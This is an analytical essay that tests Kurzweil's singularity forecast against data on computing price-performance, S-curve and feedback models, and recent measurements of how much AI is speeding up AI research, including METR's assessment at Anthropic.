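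Kurzweil chose 2045 for the singularity based on how much computing he expected to be available. In his 2005 book, $1,000 buys about 10²⁶ calculations per second by the mid-2040s, so a year's spending of about a trillion dollars would buy 10³⁵. That is a billion times his estimate for all human brains, which he had rounded to 10²⁶ by 2005, and he judged that multiple large enough for a profound transformation. The curve does not change in 2045, because an exponential has no point at which it suddenly turns upward. Kurzweil says he uses "singularity" as a metaphor and does not expect any rate of change to become infinite.

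Kurzweil's other well-known claim is that the twenty-first century will bring 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. This figure rests on a separate assumption that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade. If the rate doubles at the start of each decade, the total is 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024), or 20,460 years. If it rises smoothly from its 2000 level, the total is about 14,800. In his summary of the 2024 book, Next Big Idea Club's *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, he predicts 175 years of progress in the next ten. That requires the rate to double about every 19 months, so he seems to have switched from the pace of technology in general to the much faster pace of computing.

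### The 2024 figures

The newer chart runs from 1939 to 2023 and uses the best price-performance achieved so far. In Bessemer Venture Partners' *AI escape velocity*, Kurzweil gives its endpoints as 0.000007 and 130 billion calculations per second per dollar. On Science Friday he called a very similar rise 75-quadrillionfold, but the figures he gave there work out to 19 quadrillionfold. The book also compares several shorter periods, and each comparison implies a doubling time.

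| Period | Increase in computing per dollar | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1939–2023 | 19 quadrillion-fold | 19 months |
| 1959–2023 | 1.6 trillion-fold | 19 months |
| 1969–2016 | 2.8 billion-fold | 18 months |
| 2005–2023 | 11,200-fold | 16 months |

The growth is enormous and remarkably steady, but the line's upward bend has nearly disappeared, and Kurzweil now calls the line "roughly straight". Subtracting the second row from the first gives a doubling time of about 18 months for 1939 to 1959, a period for which he had earlier reported two to three years. The early figures depend on a handful of machines, so neither estimate is very reliable. The 2024 data support the first half of premise 1, exponential growth, but give little reason to believe that the growth rate is rising.

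This affects the forecast because Kurzweil derived its date partly from the rising rate. At 130 billion calculations per second per dollar, $1,000 bought 1.3 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second in 2023, roughly a hundredth of what the 2001 curve predicted. Letters from Prometheus' *Halfway to the Singularity* also notes this shortfall. If price-performance keeps doubling every 16 months, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁹ calculations per second in 2045, one ten-millionth of what the 2005 book assumed.

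In the 2024 book, Kurzweil still dates the Singularity to 2045 but defines it differently. He predicts that by then people will have connected their brains to computers in the cloud and expanded their minds "many millions-fold". This definition omits the earlier billionfold comparison with all human brains.

### Investment and expectation

Kurzweil's argument does not depend on Moore's law being a physical law, so showing that it isn't one does not refute him. He predicted when Moore's law would end. He also quotes Randy Isaac of IBM, who thought it was just "a set of industry expectations and goals", and then asks whether something more profound lay behind it. If Isaac is right, expectation explains the fifth paradigm, but the growth during the first four still needs an explanation.

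But the longer trend also depends on conditions, some of which Kurzweil names. In a passage from the 2005 book that *Law of Accelerating Returns* reproduces, he writes that the "economic imperative of a competitive marketplace" is the main force behind the law. That makes the longer trend an explained trend in Popper's sense.

The third premise depends most on money and belief. Kurzweil says that "research dollars are invested to create the next paradigm" while the old one is still maturing. Funders have to spend this money before the new technology can pay for itself, so they must expect it to succeed. A paradigm that physics allows could arrive decades late if too few funders believed in it, or if it needed many suppliers to commit at the same time.

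Investment also drives the rising rate in premise 1. Kurzweil attributes that rise to a feedback loop in which cheaper computing attracts more resources, which speed up the next improvement. In his second model, setting the spending N to zero stops the growth of knowledge.

Premise 2 is partly technical. Good design software makes the next chip easier to design whatever anyone expects, but someone still has to pay for the software and the chip. Premise 5 is also partly technical. Budgets don't affect whether a given amount of computing is enough for human-level AI, but they do affect when someone assembles that much computing and trains a system on it. Only premise 4, about physical limits, would be just as true if everyone stopped investing.

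In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) addresses the charge that belief produced the trend in the section "Moore's Law: Self-Fulfilling Prophecy?". He replies that similar trends appear in technologies for which nobody had predicted them. In a 2024 TED talk transcribed by The Singju Post, he added that nobody was in charge of the growth in computing, and that for its first 40 years "no one was aware of it".

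This is a good reply to the claim that people created the long trend by believing in it, and it resembles the evidence that chips were doubling before companies planned by Moore's law. But it covers only the period up to about 1979, and people can act on an expectation without knowing about a particular curve. An engineer in 1955 who had never seen such a chart could still expect next year's computer to be better. The reply also doesn't account for investment. A census office, wartime codebreakers and a space program paid for some of the early machines on the chart, and each had its own reasons for wanting faster ones.

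## Whether the long trend in computing can be extrapolated

Belief in Moore's law can't explain growth in computing before 1965, and whatever caused that growth may still be causing growth today. The investor Steve Jurvetson, who updates Kurzweil's long chart in *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009), calls the chart "the most important chart in technology business". He points out that even five-year trends with predictive value are hard to find in that business, so a century-long trend would be remarkable.

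Whether the trend lasted a century depends on a few machines from before 1945. In a second paper, *Kurzweil, Moore, and Accelerating Change*, Tuomi questioned how Kurzweil chose his machines. Plotting only the price-performance leaders of each period is reasonable, but someone choosing them decades later can easily favor the ones that fit the trend. A series that somebody else compiled for another purpose is a better check.

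### Nordhaus's 253 machines

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, the economist William Nordhaus (2007) collected prices and speeds for 253 devices, starting from arithmetic by hand. In his units, a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80 seconds has a computing power of one. He had to chain several speed tests together because no single test suits both an adding machine and a modern PC. To check the result, a colleague timed a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on a Dell computer. The two measures agreed closely, with the Dell 470 billion times as fast as a person by the direct test and 410 billion times as fast by the chained index.

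Nordhaus reports continuously compounded growth rates, so the doubling time is ln 2 divided by the rate.

| Period | Yearly growth in computing for a fixed cost | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Hand arithmetic to the 1940s | about 3% | 23 years |
| 1945–1980 | 37% | 1.9 years |
| 1980–2006 | 64% | 1.1 years |

The trend breaks sharply around the Second World War. A statistical test puts the break at 1944, though it can't rule out the neighboring years. The mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s had perhaps ten times the computing power of a skilled clerk. As late as 1946, a Japanese abacus champion beat the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in four out of five contests in Tokyo.

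Kurzweil's fitted curve rises about 6,000-fold between 1900 and 1940, whereas growth of 3 percent a year would give a little over threefold. Nordhaus warns that his early data are poor. Estimates for the same machine differ by up to a factor of three, and he considers only 12 of the 32 technologies from before 1940 reasonably well documented. But errors of that size can't explain a difference of nearly 2,000-fold. Some of the difference may come from Kurzweil's starting point. The tabulator that processed the 1890 census could count cards very quickly but could not subtract or multiply, so it makes a poor general calculator, and starting the curve from it increases the measured growth.

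This weakens premise 1, that price-performance has grown exponentially for over a century at a rising rate. With only a few early points, slow growth followed by fast growth looks much like a smooth upward bend. Growth after the war was also uneven. It was fastest in 1945–1955 and 1985–1995, and fell to 22 percent a year in the 1970s, a slowdown Nordhaus could not explain. Kurzweil's 2024 chart starts in 1939, close to the break, which is probably why its line is nearly straight. The evidence supports about eighty years of fast exponential growth. Both series show this growth, so the choice of machines matters little for that period.

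### What changed around 1944

At the average rate for 1945 to 1980, computing for a fixed cost improved about 1,600-fold between 1945 and 1965, the twenty years before Moore's article. The self-fulfilling account therefore still has trouble explaining the trend, even after Nordhaus shortened it.

Demand is an obvious possible cause of the trend both before and after 1965. Armies wanted ballistic tables and governments wanted to design atomic weapons, and they could pay for machines that no insurance company would have bought. Businesses later took over much of the buying.

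But demand can't be the whole explanation. Companies had wanted faster bookkeeping since the 1880s, and calculator sales rose steeply in the 1890s. Manufacturers competed on speed. In 1909 Burroughs advertised that its adding machine let a clerk work six times as fast. Manufacturers presumably expected to improve their products, yet decades of demand and competition produced gains of only about 3 percent a year, roughly the average for the whole economy and far below the later growth.

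Inventors probably lacked a faster switch. Nordhaus notes that relays, vacuum tubes and the idea of storing a program in the machine all entered computing around the start of the war. The new buyers arrived at about the same time, so his data can't separate their effect from that of the new technology. This partly supports Kurzweil, because belief in Moore's law did not create the trend. It also counts against him, because inventors had tools and a market for decades before the trend began.

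### Four transitions in one generation

Premise 3 holds that when one paradigm runs out, pressure produces another. Five paradigms give four transitions, all successful. A simple rule from the mathematician Laplace turns such a record into a probability. If something has succeeded in all of n trials, and we knew nothing about its chances beforehand, the probability that it succeeds next time is

(n + 1) / (n + 2).

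With n = 4, that is five in six, or 83 percent.

The rule assumes that the trials are independent and alike, and the four transitions were neither. Relays and vacuum tubes came into computing around the start of the war, transistors between 1953 and 1956, and integrated circuits in the 1960s. All four transitions happened within about 25 years, and none has happened in the roughly sixty years since. They look more like one burst of invention in electronics than four separate successes. The earliest of them also isn't evidence that a new paradigm keeps an old trend going, because in Nordhaus's figures the fast growth had not started yet.

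Most of the growth on the chart occurred within one paradigm. If computing improved at a steady pace from 1939 to 2023, about two thirds of the doublings came after 1965. Nordhaus similarly observes that the gains in the three decades before 2006 came from refining one design, a stored-program computer built around descendants of Intel's first microprocessor.

*Machines of Loving Grace*, the chapter on Kurzweil in Adam Becker's book *More Everything Forever* (2025), describes a case in which the same reasoning would have failed. For thousands of years the fastest way to travel was a horse, at about 35 miles per hour. Steam trains overtook horses after 1830, followed by cars, airplanes and liquid-fueled rockets. That is also four transitions, so Laplace's rule would again have given an 83 percent chance of a fifth. In May 1969 the crew of Apollo 10 returned from the Moon at 24,816 miles per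 hour, about 700 times as fast as a horse, and that record still stood when Becker wrote.

Physics allows speeds much higher than Apollo 10's, since the Parker Solar Probe can pass 430,000 miles per hour by falling toward the Sun. But sending people much faster than Apollo 10 would cost an enormous amount, and nobody has had a good enough reason to pay for it. Computing is in a better position because customers keep finding uses for more of it. Still, Becker's example shows that a technology can reach its limits without a successor to replace it, even after several transitions in a row.

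A successor to silicon would also have to improve at the rate Kurzweil expects. The economist Arnold Kling objects that Kurzweil expects the cost of computing to keep falling at the same rate after chips stop shrinking, but gives no reason why later technologies should match it. Economists distrust forecasts that extend a series from its own past during a structural change, and replacing silicon would be a large one. If the successor arrived ten years late and then improved at the old rate, every later date on Kurzweil's timetable would slip by ten years, and if it improved half as fast, the delay would keep growing.

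Tuomi made a related objection, that chips had developed under very special economic conditions. Kurzweil replied that special circumstances of some kind always come along, and that a blocked technology draws in a new one. He has a point, since a skeptic who called military demand special in 1950, or the IBM PC special in 1985, would have been wrong to expect the growth to stop. But when a technology is blocked, the only guarantee is that people will look for a replacement. And if the special circumstances are new each time, past ones are weak evidence about whether the next will be as favorable.

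### Modis and the S-curve

The physicist Theodore Modis thinks the long trend is itself an S-curve. Kurzweil accepts that each paradigm follows an S-curve, so the two disagree only about the long trend. According to Fisher and Severini, Modis believes he has probably fitted more S-curves to data than anyone in history.

The standard S-curve is the logistic,

x = M / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))),

where M is the ceiling, t₀ the midpoint and r the early growth rate. Long before the midpoint it is almost exactly exponential. When growth has reached a share p of the ceiling, an exponential that matched the early data is higher by a factor of 1/(1 − p).

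| Share of the ceiling | Exponential is higher by | Growth still to come |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 100-fold |
| 13% | 15% | 7.7-fold |
| 50% | 100% | 2-fold |

Estimates for early computers differ by up to a factor of three, so nobody could use such data to tell exponential growth from logistic growth, which levels off at a ceiling, until growth was well past halfway to that ceiling. A straight line on a logarithmic chart is therefore no evidence that the ceiling is far away.

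Modis goes further and tries to locate the ceiling. An exponential curve appears to have a "knee" where it starts to look explosive. Modis (2011) argues in *There Will Be No Singularity* that the curve has reached no more than about 13 percent of its ceiling at that point. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, he concludes that growth after Kurzweil's knee can add only about one more order of magnitude.

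This step doesn't work, at least for computing. Where an exponential seems to turn upward depends on the scale of the chart, and on a linear scale ending at the present, the turn appears a few doublings ago. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 gives about 37 times as much computing per dollar as its P100 of 2016. A tenfold limit on growth from 2005, when Kurzweil published *The Singularity Is Near*, would have been reached long ago.

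Modis's other evidence concerns milestones in the history of life and technology rather than the price of computing. His research supplied much of the milestone data in Kurzweil's 2005 book, so he and Kurzweil drew opposite conclusions from much the same list. Modis assumed that the complexity of each milestone is inversely proportional to the time until the next. His later paper, *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024), fits both kinds of curve to 27 milestones and puts the midpoint of the S-curve at about 1990.

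The two curves give very different forecasts for the years after that. According to Modis, the exponential implied more milestones in 2025 alone than in the whole twentieth century, which did not happen. But the S-curve implies that the pace of change should be falling, and that the baby boomers will have seen more change than anyone before or after them. Progress in AI, at least, has sped up. Epoch AI's index of the most capable models has risen by 14 points a year since the first "reasoning" models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without that feature.

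Fitting a curve to Kurzweil's milestones may not be worthwhile. Becker argues that people remember recent history in detail and distant history in outline, so any list of important events gets denser toward the present. Kurzweil's list leaves out gunpowder, Newtonian physics and the railroad. Kurzweil found the same pattern in lists from fifteen sources, but their compilers all looked back from about the same date, so their agreement doesn't answer the objection.

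### Bess's shrinking intervals

The historian Michael Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, tries to show that the forecast leads to an absurd result. Kurzweil says that the twentieth century achieved as much as twenty years would at the pace of 2000, and that the same amount of progress would next take 14 years and then 7. If the intervals keep halving, Bess calculates, the fifteenth comes within 28 years, and all the technological change of the twentieth century would have to be matched in under eight hours.

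In Kurzweil's book, though, 14 and 7 years are the times needed for successive *equal* blocks of progress, each worth twenty years at the pace of 2000. If the rate of progress doubles every decade, as Kurzweil assumes, each block takes less time than the one before, but the times don't keep halving.

| Block | Time needed according to Bess | Time needed if the rate doubles every decade |
|---|---|---|
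| First | 14 years | 12.5 years |
| Second | 7 years | 6.6 years |
| Third | 3.5 years | 4.5 years |
| Fourth | 1.75 years | 3.4 years |
| Fifteenth | 7.5 hours | 11 months |

The first two rows are close enough to explain the mistake. A century's progress in 11 months is still an extraordinary claim, but it is not mathematically absurd.

Bess's sequence fits infinitely many steps into 28 years, so it describes growth that becomes infinite on a definite date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) distinguishes this from Kurzweil's double exponential, which gets very large but is finite at every date. Kurzweil preferred the double exponential partly because he doubted that anyone could get infinite knowledge "from a finite world". The paper also notes that economists regard even plain exponential growth as a "knife-edge" case, because it needs the kind of exact proportionality that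 Kurzweil built into his equations. So we have no general reason to expect a steady doubling time to last.

Becker retells a good example of growth toward infinity. In 1960, researchers at the University of Illinois found that world population had grown faster than exponentially for two thousand years, and that their curve reached infinity on November 13, 2026. They were joking about the date, which has now passed with a little over eight billion people alive. The growth rate peaked in 1963, so a curve that had fitted two thousand years of history began to fail three years after it was published.

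Bess has a stronger argument when he says that every real exponential ends. His example is a nuclear chain reaction, in which each splitting atom sets off two more until the fuel runs out or blows apart. A few kilograms of uranium contain about 10²⁵ atoms, enough for at most 83 doublings. Computing per dollar doubled about 54 times between 1939 and 2023. Knowing that exponential growth must end does little to help us predict when, unless we also know how far away the limit is.

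### Computing per dollar since 2005

Processor clock speeds stopped rising around 2004, so the years since then are the best available test of what happens when a paradigm runs into trouble. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) extended Nordhaus's approach to 2022, using standard speed tests and the prices of individual chips. The paper gives yearly rates in base-10 logarithms, so a fall listed as 9 percent a year is really about 19 percent. The table converts these rates into the time it took the cost of computing to halve.

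| Type of work | 2000–2005 | 2005–2015 | 2015–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPUs, many tasks at once | 1.2 years | 2.8 years | 5.9 years |
| CPUs, one task at a time | 2.7 years | 4.8 years | 12.5 years |
| GPUs | – | 2.1 years | 3.7 years |

The CPU rows use tests of whole-number arithmetic, and the GPU series starts in 2006. Improvement slows in every row. The figure of 12.5 years is very uncertain, and the data are consistent with no improvement at all. On another of Coyle and Hampton's tests, single tasks in floating-point arithmetic, the cost rose by about 15 percent a year after 2015. They suggest that demand for high-performance computing and the pandemic's supply problems contributed to this. The test results come mainly from high-end servers, so they may not describe laptops or phones well.

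The second row is hard to reconcile with premise 3. Running one task faster helps nearly all software without rewriting. Customers had paid for this for decades, and everyone in the industry knew by 2005 that the old method had stopped working, so the pressure for a new paradigm was about as strong as it could be. Two decades later, no new kind of switch has restored the old pace. Engineers focused instead on chips that do many things at once, which help greatly with work that can be divided up but hardly at all with the rest.

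Neural network computations are easy to split across processors, and the record there is much better. Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49 percent more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, a doubling every 1.7 years (90 percent confidence interval: 1.4 to 2.3 years). Performance per dollar barely rose until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Twelve quarters of data with one jump can't establish a trend, and comparing only the first and last quarters gives a doubling time of 2.1 years. But the 37-fold gain over the nine years from the P100 to the GB300 also works out to a doubling every 1.7 years, so the estimate is probably not far off.

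Coyle and Hampton found that GPUs improved only half as fast after 2015 as Epoch AI did, mostly because they measured ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI uses the best speed on each chip's data sheet, adjusted for the number of bits, and AI chips have gained a lot from circuits that only multiply the tables of numbers neural networks use. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, attributes the gains to more transistors, better manufacturing and this kind of specialization. Designers can move a calculation from a general circuit to a specialized one only once. After that, gains have to come from better specialized circuits or better manufacturing.

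Kurzweil gets a doubling time of 16 months for 2005 to 2023 by following the best price-performance available, switching from general processors to AI chips when those become the better value. This is sensible for forecasting AI, but it is a poor guide to the price of computing in general, which on most of these measures has fallen much more slowly since 2005 than it did in the 1990s.

### Graphics processors and stacked chips

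GPUs are better described as an extension of Kurzweil's fifth paradigm than as a new one, though he could argue that they arrived just when CPU progress ran out. They use the same transistors as CPUs, made in the same factories with the same machines, and differ only in how those transistors are arranged. When silicon transistors stop improving, both will lose their main source of progress, whereas transistors did not share the limits of vacuum tubes. Kurzweil does deserve credit for expecting in 2001 that the arithmetic of neural networks would be much cheaper than other computing.

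Stacking is a stronger candidate because Kurzweil named three-dimensional computing as the sixth paradigm and included stacked silicon among the possible technologies. In *One Half an Argument*, published on Edge in the early 2000s, he expected flat chips to reach their limits in ten to fifteen years and wrote that dozens of projects were already working on three-dimensional replacements. Memory makers now routinely stack layers, and makers of logic chips are starting to do the same.

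His chart measures price, however, and stacking alone does little to lower it. A second layer of transistors needs most of the same manufacturing steps as the first, so it raises the cost almost as much as it raises the number of transistors. Stacking saves space and shortens wires, but earlier paradigms eventually made each calculation thousands of times cheaper. Tsu-Jae King Liu, an engineer who co-invented the FinFET and sits on Intel's board, told Becker that the cost per transistor has risen in the most recent generations. She expects the number of transistors in a given volume to keep growing, but not exponentially. Unless manufacturers learn to make many layers for little more than the price of one, stacking also belongs to the fifth paradigm.

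Carbon nanotube circuits, which Kurzweil favored in 2005 as the replacement for silicon, have not reached the market. Becker sees no obvious successor to silicon, and says quantum computers promise large gains on only a few specialized problems. Commercial chips still space their gates more than 40 nanometers apart, so manufacturers have some room left to shrink them, though doing so has become slow and expensive. Becker therefore overstates the case when he cites the smallest transistors ever made, about 0.3 nanometers across, as the reason silicon transistors will never get appreciably smaller.

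Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and a new technology to continue the growth. Silicon lasted longer than he predicted, and specialization kept the growth going for the work that AI companies care about most. The outcome for AI chips is fairly close to his forecast, but it didn't involve a new paradigm. It therefore can't count as a fifth successful transition, and no transition since the 1960s has supported Premise 3.

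### How far away the limits are

Premise 4, that the physical limits of computing are remote, is true of matter in general but doubtful for the chips people can make. If AI chips keep doubling their performance per dollar every 1.7 years, they will improve about 8,000-fold between 2023 and 2045. Ho and colleagues estimated that current types of chips can become only about 200 times more energy-efficient than Nvidia's H100. If the price trend held and efficiency reached that limit, a 2045 chip would need about 40 times as much electricity per dollar of hardware as the H100.

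An H100 draws about 700 watts, so at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour it uses around $2,500 of electricity in five years, roughly a tenth of its price. Forty times as much electricity would cost nearly four times as much as the hardware. Cheaper chips would then hardly reduce the cost of computing, because most of that cost would be electricity. If energy efficiency instead improved as fast as prices fell from 2023, chips would use up the 200-fold improvement by about 2036, and a different kind of computer would have to supply the growth for the remaining nine years.

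## Whether cheaper computing leads to a singularity

Even if chips keep improving at today's pace until 2045, a singularity would also require cheap computing to yield machines as intelligent as people (premise 5), and those machines to speed up their own improvement (premise 2 applied to intelligence). Whether that self-improvement becomes explosive or tapers off depends largely on one exponent.

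### Growth that reaches infinity

Let x be the capability of the best machines, and suppose that better machines make further progress faster:

dx/dt = k × x^p.

Here k is a constant, and p measures how strongly capability feeds back on progress. If p is 1, x grows at a rate proportional to its size, so it grows exponentially and never becomes infinite. Otherwise each doubling takes 2^(1 − p) times as long as the last. In the table, the first doubling is assumed to take two years.

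| p | Each doubling, compared with the last | Ten doublings take | Growth becomes infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% longer | 150 years | never |
| 0.9 | 7% longer | 28 years | never |
| 1 | the same | 20 years | never |
| 1.1 | 7% shorter | 15 years | 30 years |
| 2 | 50% shorter | just under 4 years | 4 years |

When p is above 1, the doubling times shrink so fast that their sum is finite. For p = 2, they are two years, one year, six months and so on, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Physical limits would stop any real machine from doing this, but many doublings could happen first.

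The rows for 0.9 and 1.1 describe completely different futures, but their first few doublings look much alike. If the data are as noisy as those on computing, we could watch a technology for a decade without knowing which row described it.

Kurzweil's double exponential stays finite because its doubling times shrink roughly like 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, which is slower than halving each time. Unlike the halving series, this one has no finite sum, so infinitely many doublings would take forever. That is consistent with his metaphorical use of "singularity".

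The computer scientist Ed Felten argues in Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* that a literal singularity needs growth faster than any exponential, and that virtually nothing in nature or human affairs grows that way. The AI researcher Paul Christiano objected in the comments that population once did, with its growth rate rising from about 0.001 percent a year to 0.01, then 0.1, then 1 percent. The Illinois researchers fitted a curve reaching infinity in 2026 to this same history, so Felten's generalization is too strong.

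Christiano agreed that growth rates can't keep rising forever. He asked whether they could reach 10 or 100 percent a year before they stop rising. Most people would call growth that fast a singularity. This is a better question than whether growth can speed up forever, because Kurzweil's forecast doesn't require infinite growth either.

### Chess ratings

Exponential growth isn't necessarily explosive. In a second post from January 2018 on the Princeton CITP blog, Felten gives the example of a savings account that pays 1 percent interest, which grows exponentially but doesn't make anyone suddenly rich. He also cites computer chess, where the best programs' Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength, rose in a nearly straight line for more than thirty years while the hardware and the algorithms both improved exponentially.

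Felten suggests that if designing machines is like playing chess, then intelligence improves at a rate proportional to its own logarithm. After time T, it has grown roughly in proportion to T × log T, which is barely faster than linear growth. He thinks believers in an intelligence explosion need to argue that machine design doesn't work this way, though he doesn't claim to know that it does.

The example is problematic because Elo is itself a logarithmic scale. A player rated 100 points above another should score 64 percent against them, which is odds of 1.78 to 1. Another 100 points multiplies the odds by 1.78 again, and a lead of 400 points gives odds of 10 to 1. A program whose rating rises linearly, by the same number of points every year, therefore multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent by the same factor every year, which is exponential growth.

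To tell whether feedback will be explosive, we would have to measure how much sooner a better machine finds the next improvement, rather than plot intelligence on whichever scale seems natural.

Kurzweil partly agreed with Felten's premise long before Felten wrote. In his 2003 reply to Tuomi, he conceded that exponential gains in hardware often produce only linear gains in ability. *Summary*, a digest of the philosopher David Thorstad's paper *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, cites Thompson and colleagues (2022), who found the same pattern outside chess, in Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modeling of oil reservoirs. Transistor counts on the best chips rose about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

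But steady progress still eventually reaches any fixed level. Chess programs gained rating points at a roughly constant pace, and one of them beat the world champion in 1997. Linear gains are therefore compatible with premise 5, which only requires machines to reach the human level, but they cast doubt on the conclusion, which requires progress to get much faster afterward.

The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, describes a case where self-improvement levels off quickly. Suppose that designing a mind of intelligence I takes work proportional to I², and that a team builds an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team. That AI has twice the team's capacity, so it can design a successor √2 times as intelligent as itself, a gain of about 41 percent. The next gain is only about 19 percent, and the gains keep shrinking as intelligence approaches twice that of the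 first AI.

Naam's ceiling assumes that every generation gets the same amount of time and starts from scratch. If the work accumulates instead, I² grows at a rate proportional to I. Since the rate of change of I² is 2I × dI/dt, the I cancels and dI/dt is constant, so intelligence grows linearly, without a ceiling. Linear growth isn't a takeoff, so Naam's conclusion still holds under his N² assumption.

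### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves attacked an earlier step in Kurzweil's argument. In *The Singularity Isn't Near*, which MIT Technology Review published in 2011, they wrote that the law of accelerating returns is not a physical law. It predicts future progress from past progress, they argued, and such laws can stop holding. Popper made the same point about trends.

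AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* summarizes Allen and Greaves's main argument, which is that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. We could get the software by understanding the brain in detail, by duplicating a brain without understanding it, or by building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves expected none of the three to succeed by 2045.

They focused mostly on the first route, Kurzweil's own. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their idea of a "complexity brake", which is that the closer researchers look at the brain, the more variation they find, so each step toward understanding it reveals more left to understand. *Existential risk from AI* reprints a passage in which they argue that Kurzweil's timetable would need "a massive acceleration of our scientific progress", whereas a complexity brake would slow progress down.

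Kurzweil answered in the same magazine that October. He wrote that most scientific laws aren't physical laws in Allen's sense, but describe the combined result of many smaller events. For example, we can predict the pressure of a gas without being able to predict the path of any one molecule. Returning to the small size of the genome, he argued that much of the brain must repeat a few patterns many times. If every circuit were unique, the brain's design would take up hundreds of trillions of bytes, far more than the genome holds.

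The gas comparison is weaker than it looks. Researchers and investors sometimes give up when returns get poor, whereas the molecules in a gas keep moving, and physicists can derive the gas's pressure from that motion.

Kurzweil's genome argument is better, but it doesn't show what he needed it to, because a short recipe can produce a result that is very hard to understand. For example, the program that trains a modern neural network is fairly short, but the trained network can contain hundreds of billions of numbers that researchers can only partly interpret. So Kurzweil was right that a short recipe might be enough for intelligence, and Allen and Greaves were right that taking the finished product apart is slow.

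AI has since advanced by the third route. Companies trained large neural networks without a detailed model of the brain, so the complexity brake hardly slowed them. Allen and Greaves had considered building AI from scratch but thought the systems of their day were too brittle to lead far. By May 2026, the Anthropic model Mythos had an 80 percent success rate on software tasks that take a human expert about three hours.

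This weakens both sides, though not equally. The part of Premise 5 about knowledge of the brain fails, but the other part, that abundant computing would make human-level AI possible within a few decades, looks far stronger than it did in 2011. Allen and Greaves expected that people would still be wondering at the end of this century whether the singularity was near, but their main reason no longer applies.

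### How strong the feedback has to be

For a long time, people argued for Premise 2 by analogy with engineers using computers to design computers. Researchers have now begun to measure it for AI.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask under what conditions AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing stopped growing. They use A for algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a model of given ability needs half as much computing to train. Their key quantity is the percentage by which the pace of improvement rises when A rises by 1 percent. This quantity plays the same role as p in the equation above, so progress accelerates by itself only if the quantity exceeds 1.

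In ordinary industries, including semiconductors, the figure is well below 1 because ideas get harder to find. AI adds a second path, in which better algorithms make better models, and those models help find still better algorithms. The strength of this path adds to that of the first.

Cunningham and colleagues measure AI ability with Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks. They calculate that the loop can sustain itself only if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. From engineers' reports of how much AI speeds them up, they estimate that each point raises productivity by about 9 percent. The index has recently risen about 14 points a year, so research productivity would have to rise sevenfold each year, but the estimate implies a rise of a little over threefold. The loop was therefore too weak to sustain itself in September 2026, although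 Cunningham and colleagues think it is getting stronger and don't rule out that it will cross the threshold soon.

They also explain how progress could accelerate for a while and then stall. Suppose training a model involves two steps that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step a hundred times cheaper almost halves the total cost. After that, even unlimited progress on the same step saves almost nothing, because the other step accounts for nearly all the remaining cost. A measured speed-up could therefore be either the start of an explosion or a temporary spurt.

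### METR's measurements at Anthropic

The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, had staff at Anthropic for over eleven weeks. They studied internal data, interviewed about fifteen employees, and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists the figures behind the estimate.

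| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 (1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR) |
| Anthropic's version of the Epoch AI index | 1.9 (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |

METR guesses that AI itself causes about 80 percent of the current speed-up. It is less sure about the start of the acceleration in late 2025, when other factors probably mattered too. The lower figure for all developers might mean that earlier scores understated Anthropic's models, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

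Outsiders can't check "a majority of the evidence" that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it, saying that it could help other developers. METR saw the evidence and stands by its conclusion, so the redactions are no reason to dismiss the result, but readers have to rely on one team's judgment. Public data alone would make a weaker case. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that someone who plots only the released models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise a steady pace, and that including the internal models rules this out.

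A twofold speed-up in models requires a much larger speed-up in research. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, reasons in three steps in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

Models improve because companies use more computing for training and because algorithms get better. METR is confident that training compute did not grow faster than before, so faster algorithmic progress must account for all of the acceleration. If each source had contributed one unit of progress a year and the total then doubled from two units to four, computing would still contribute one and algorithms would contribute three, three times as much as before. Cotra estimates that algorithmic progress became two to three times as fast.

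Second, finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as labor. If the two matter equally, the pace of progress rises with the square root of the labor, so a speed-up of two to three times requires four to nine times as much labor. Third, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the labor required to perhaps ten times as much. Anthropic's staff say informally that AI makes them about twelve times as productive. That is fairly close to the tenfold figure, but people are poor judges of their own productivity, and the tenfold figure depends on assumptions that Cotra calls very uncertain.

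If Cotra is roughly right, premise 2 is true, but the feedback is much weaker than in Kurzweil's equations, which assume exact proportionality. At Anthropic, about ten times as much research work has coincided with only twice the progress.

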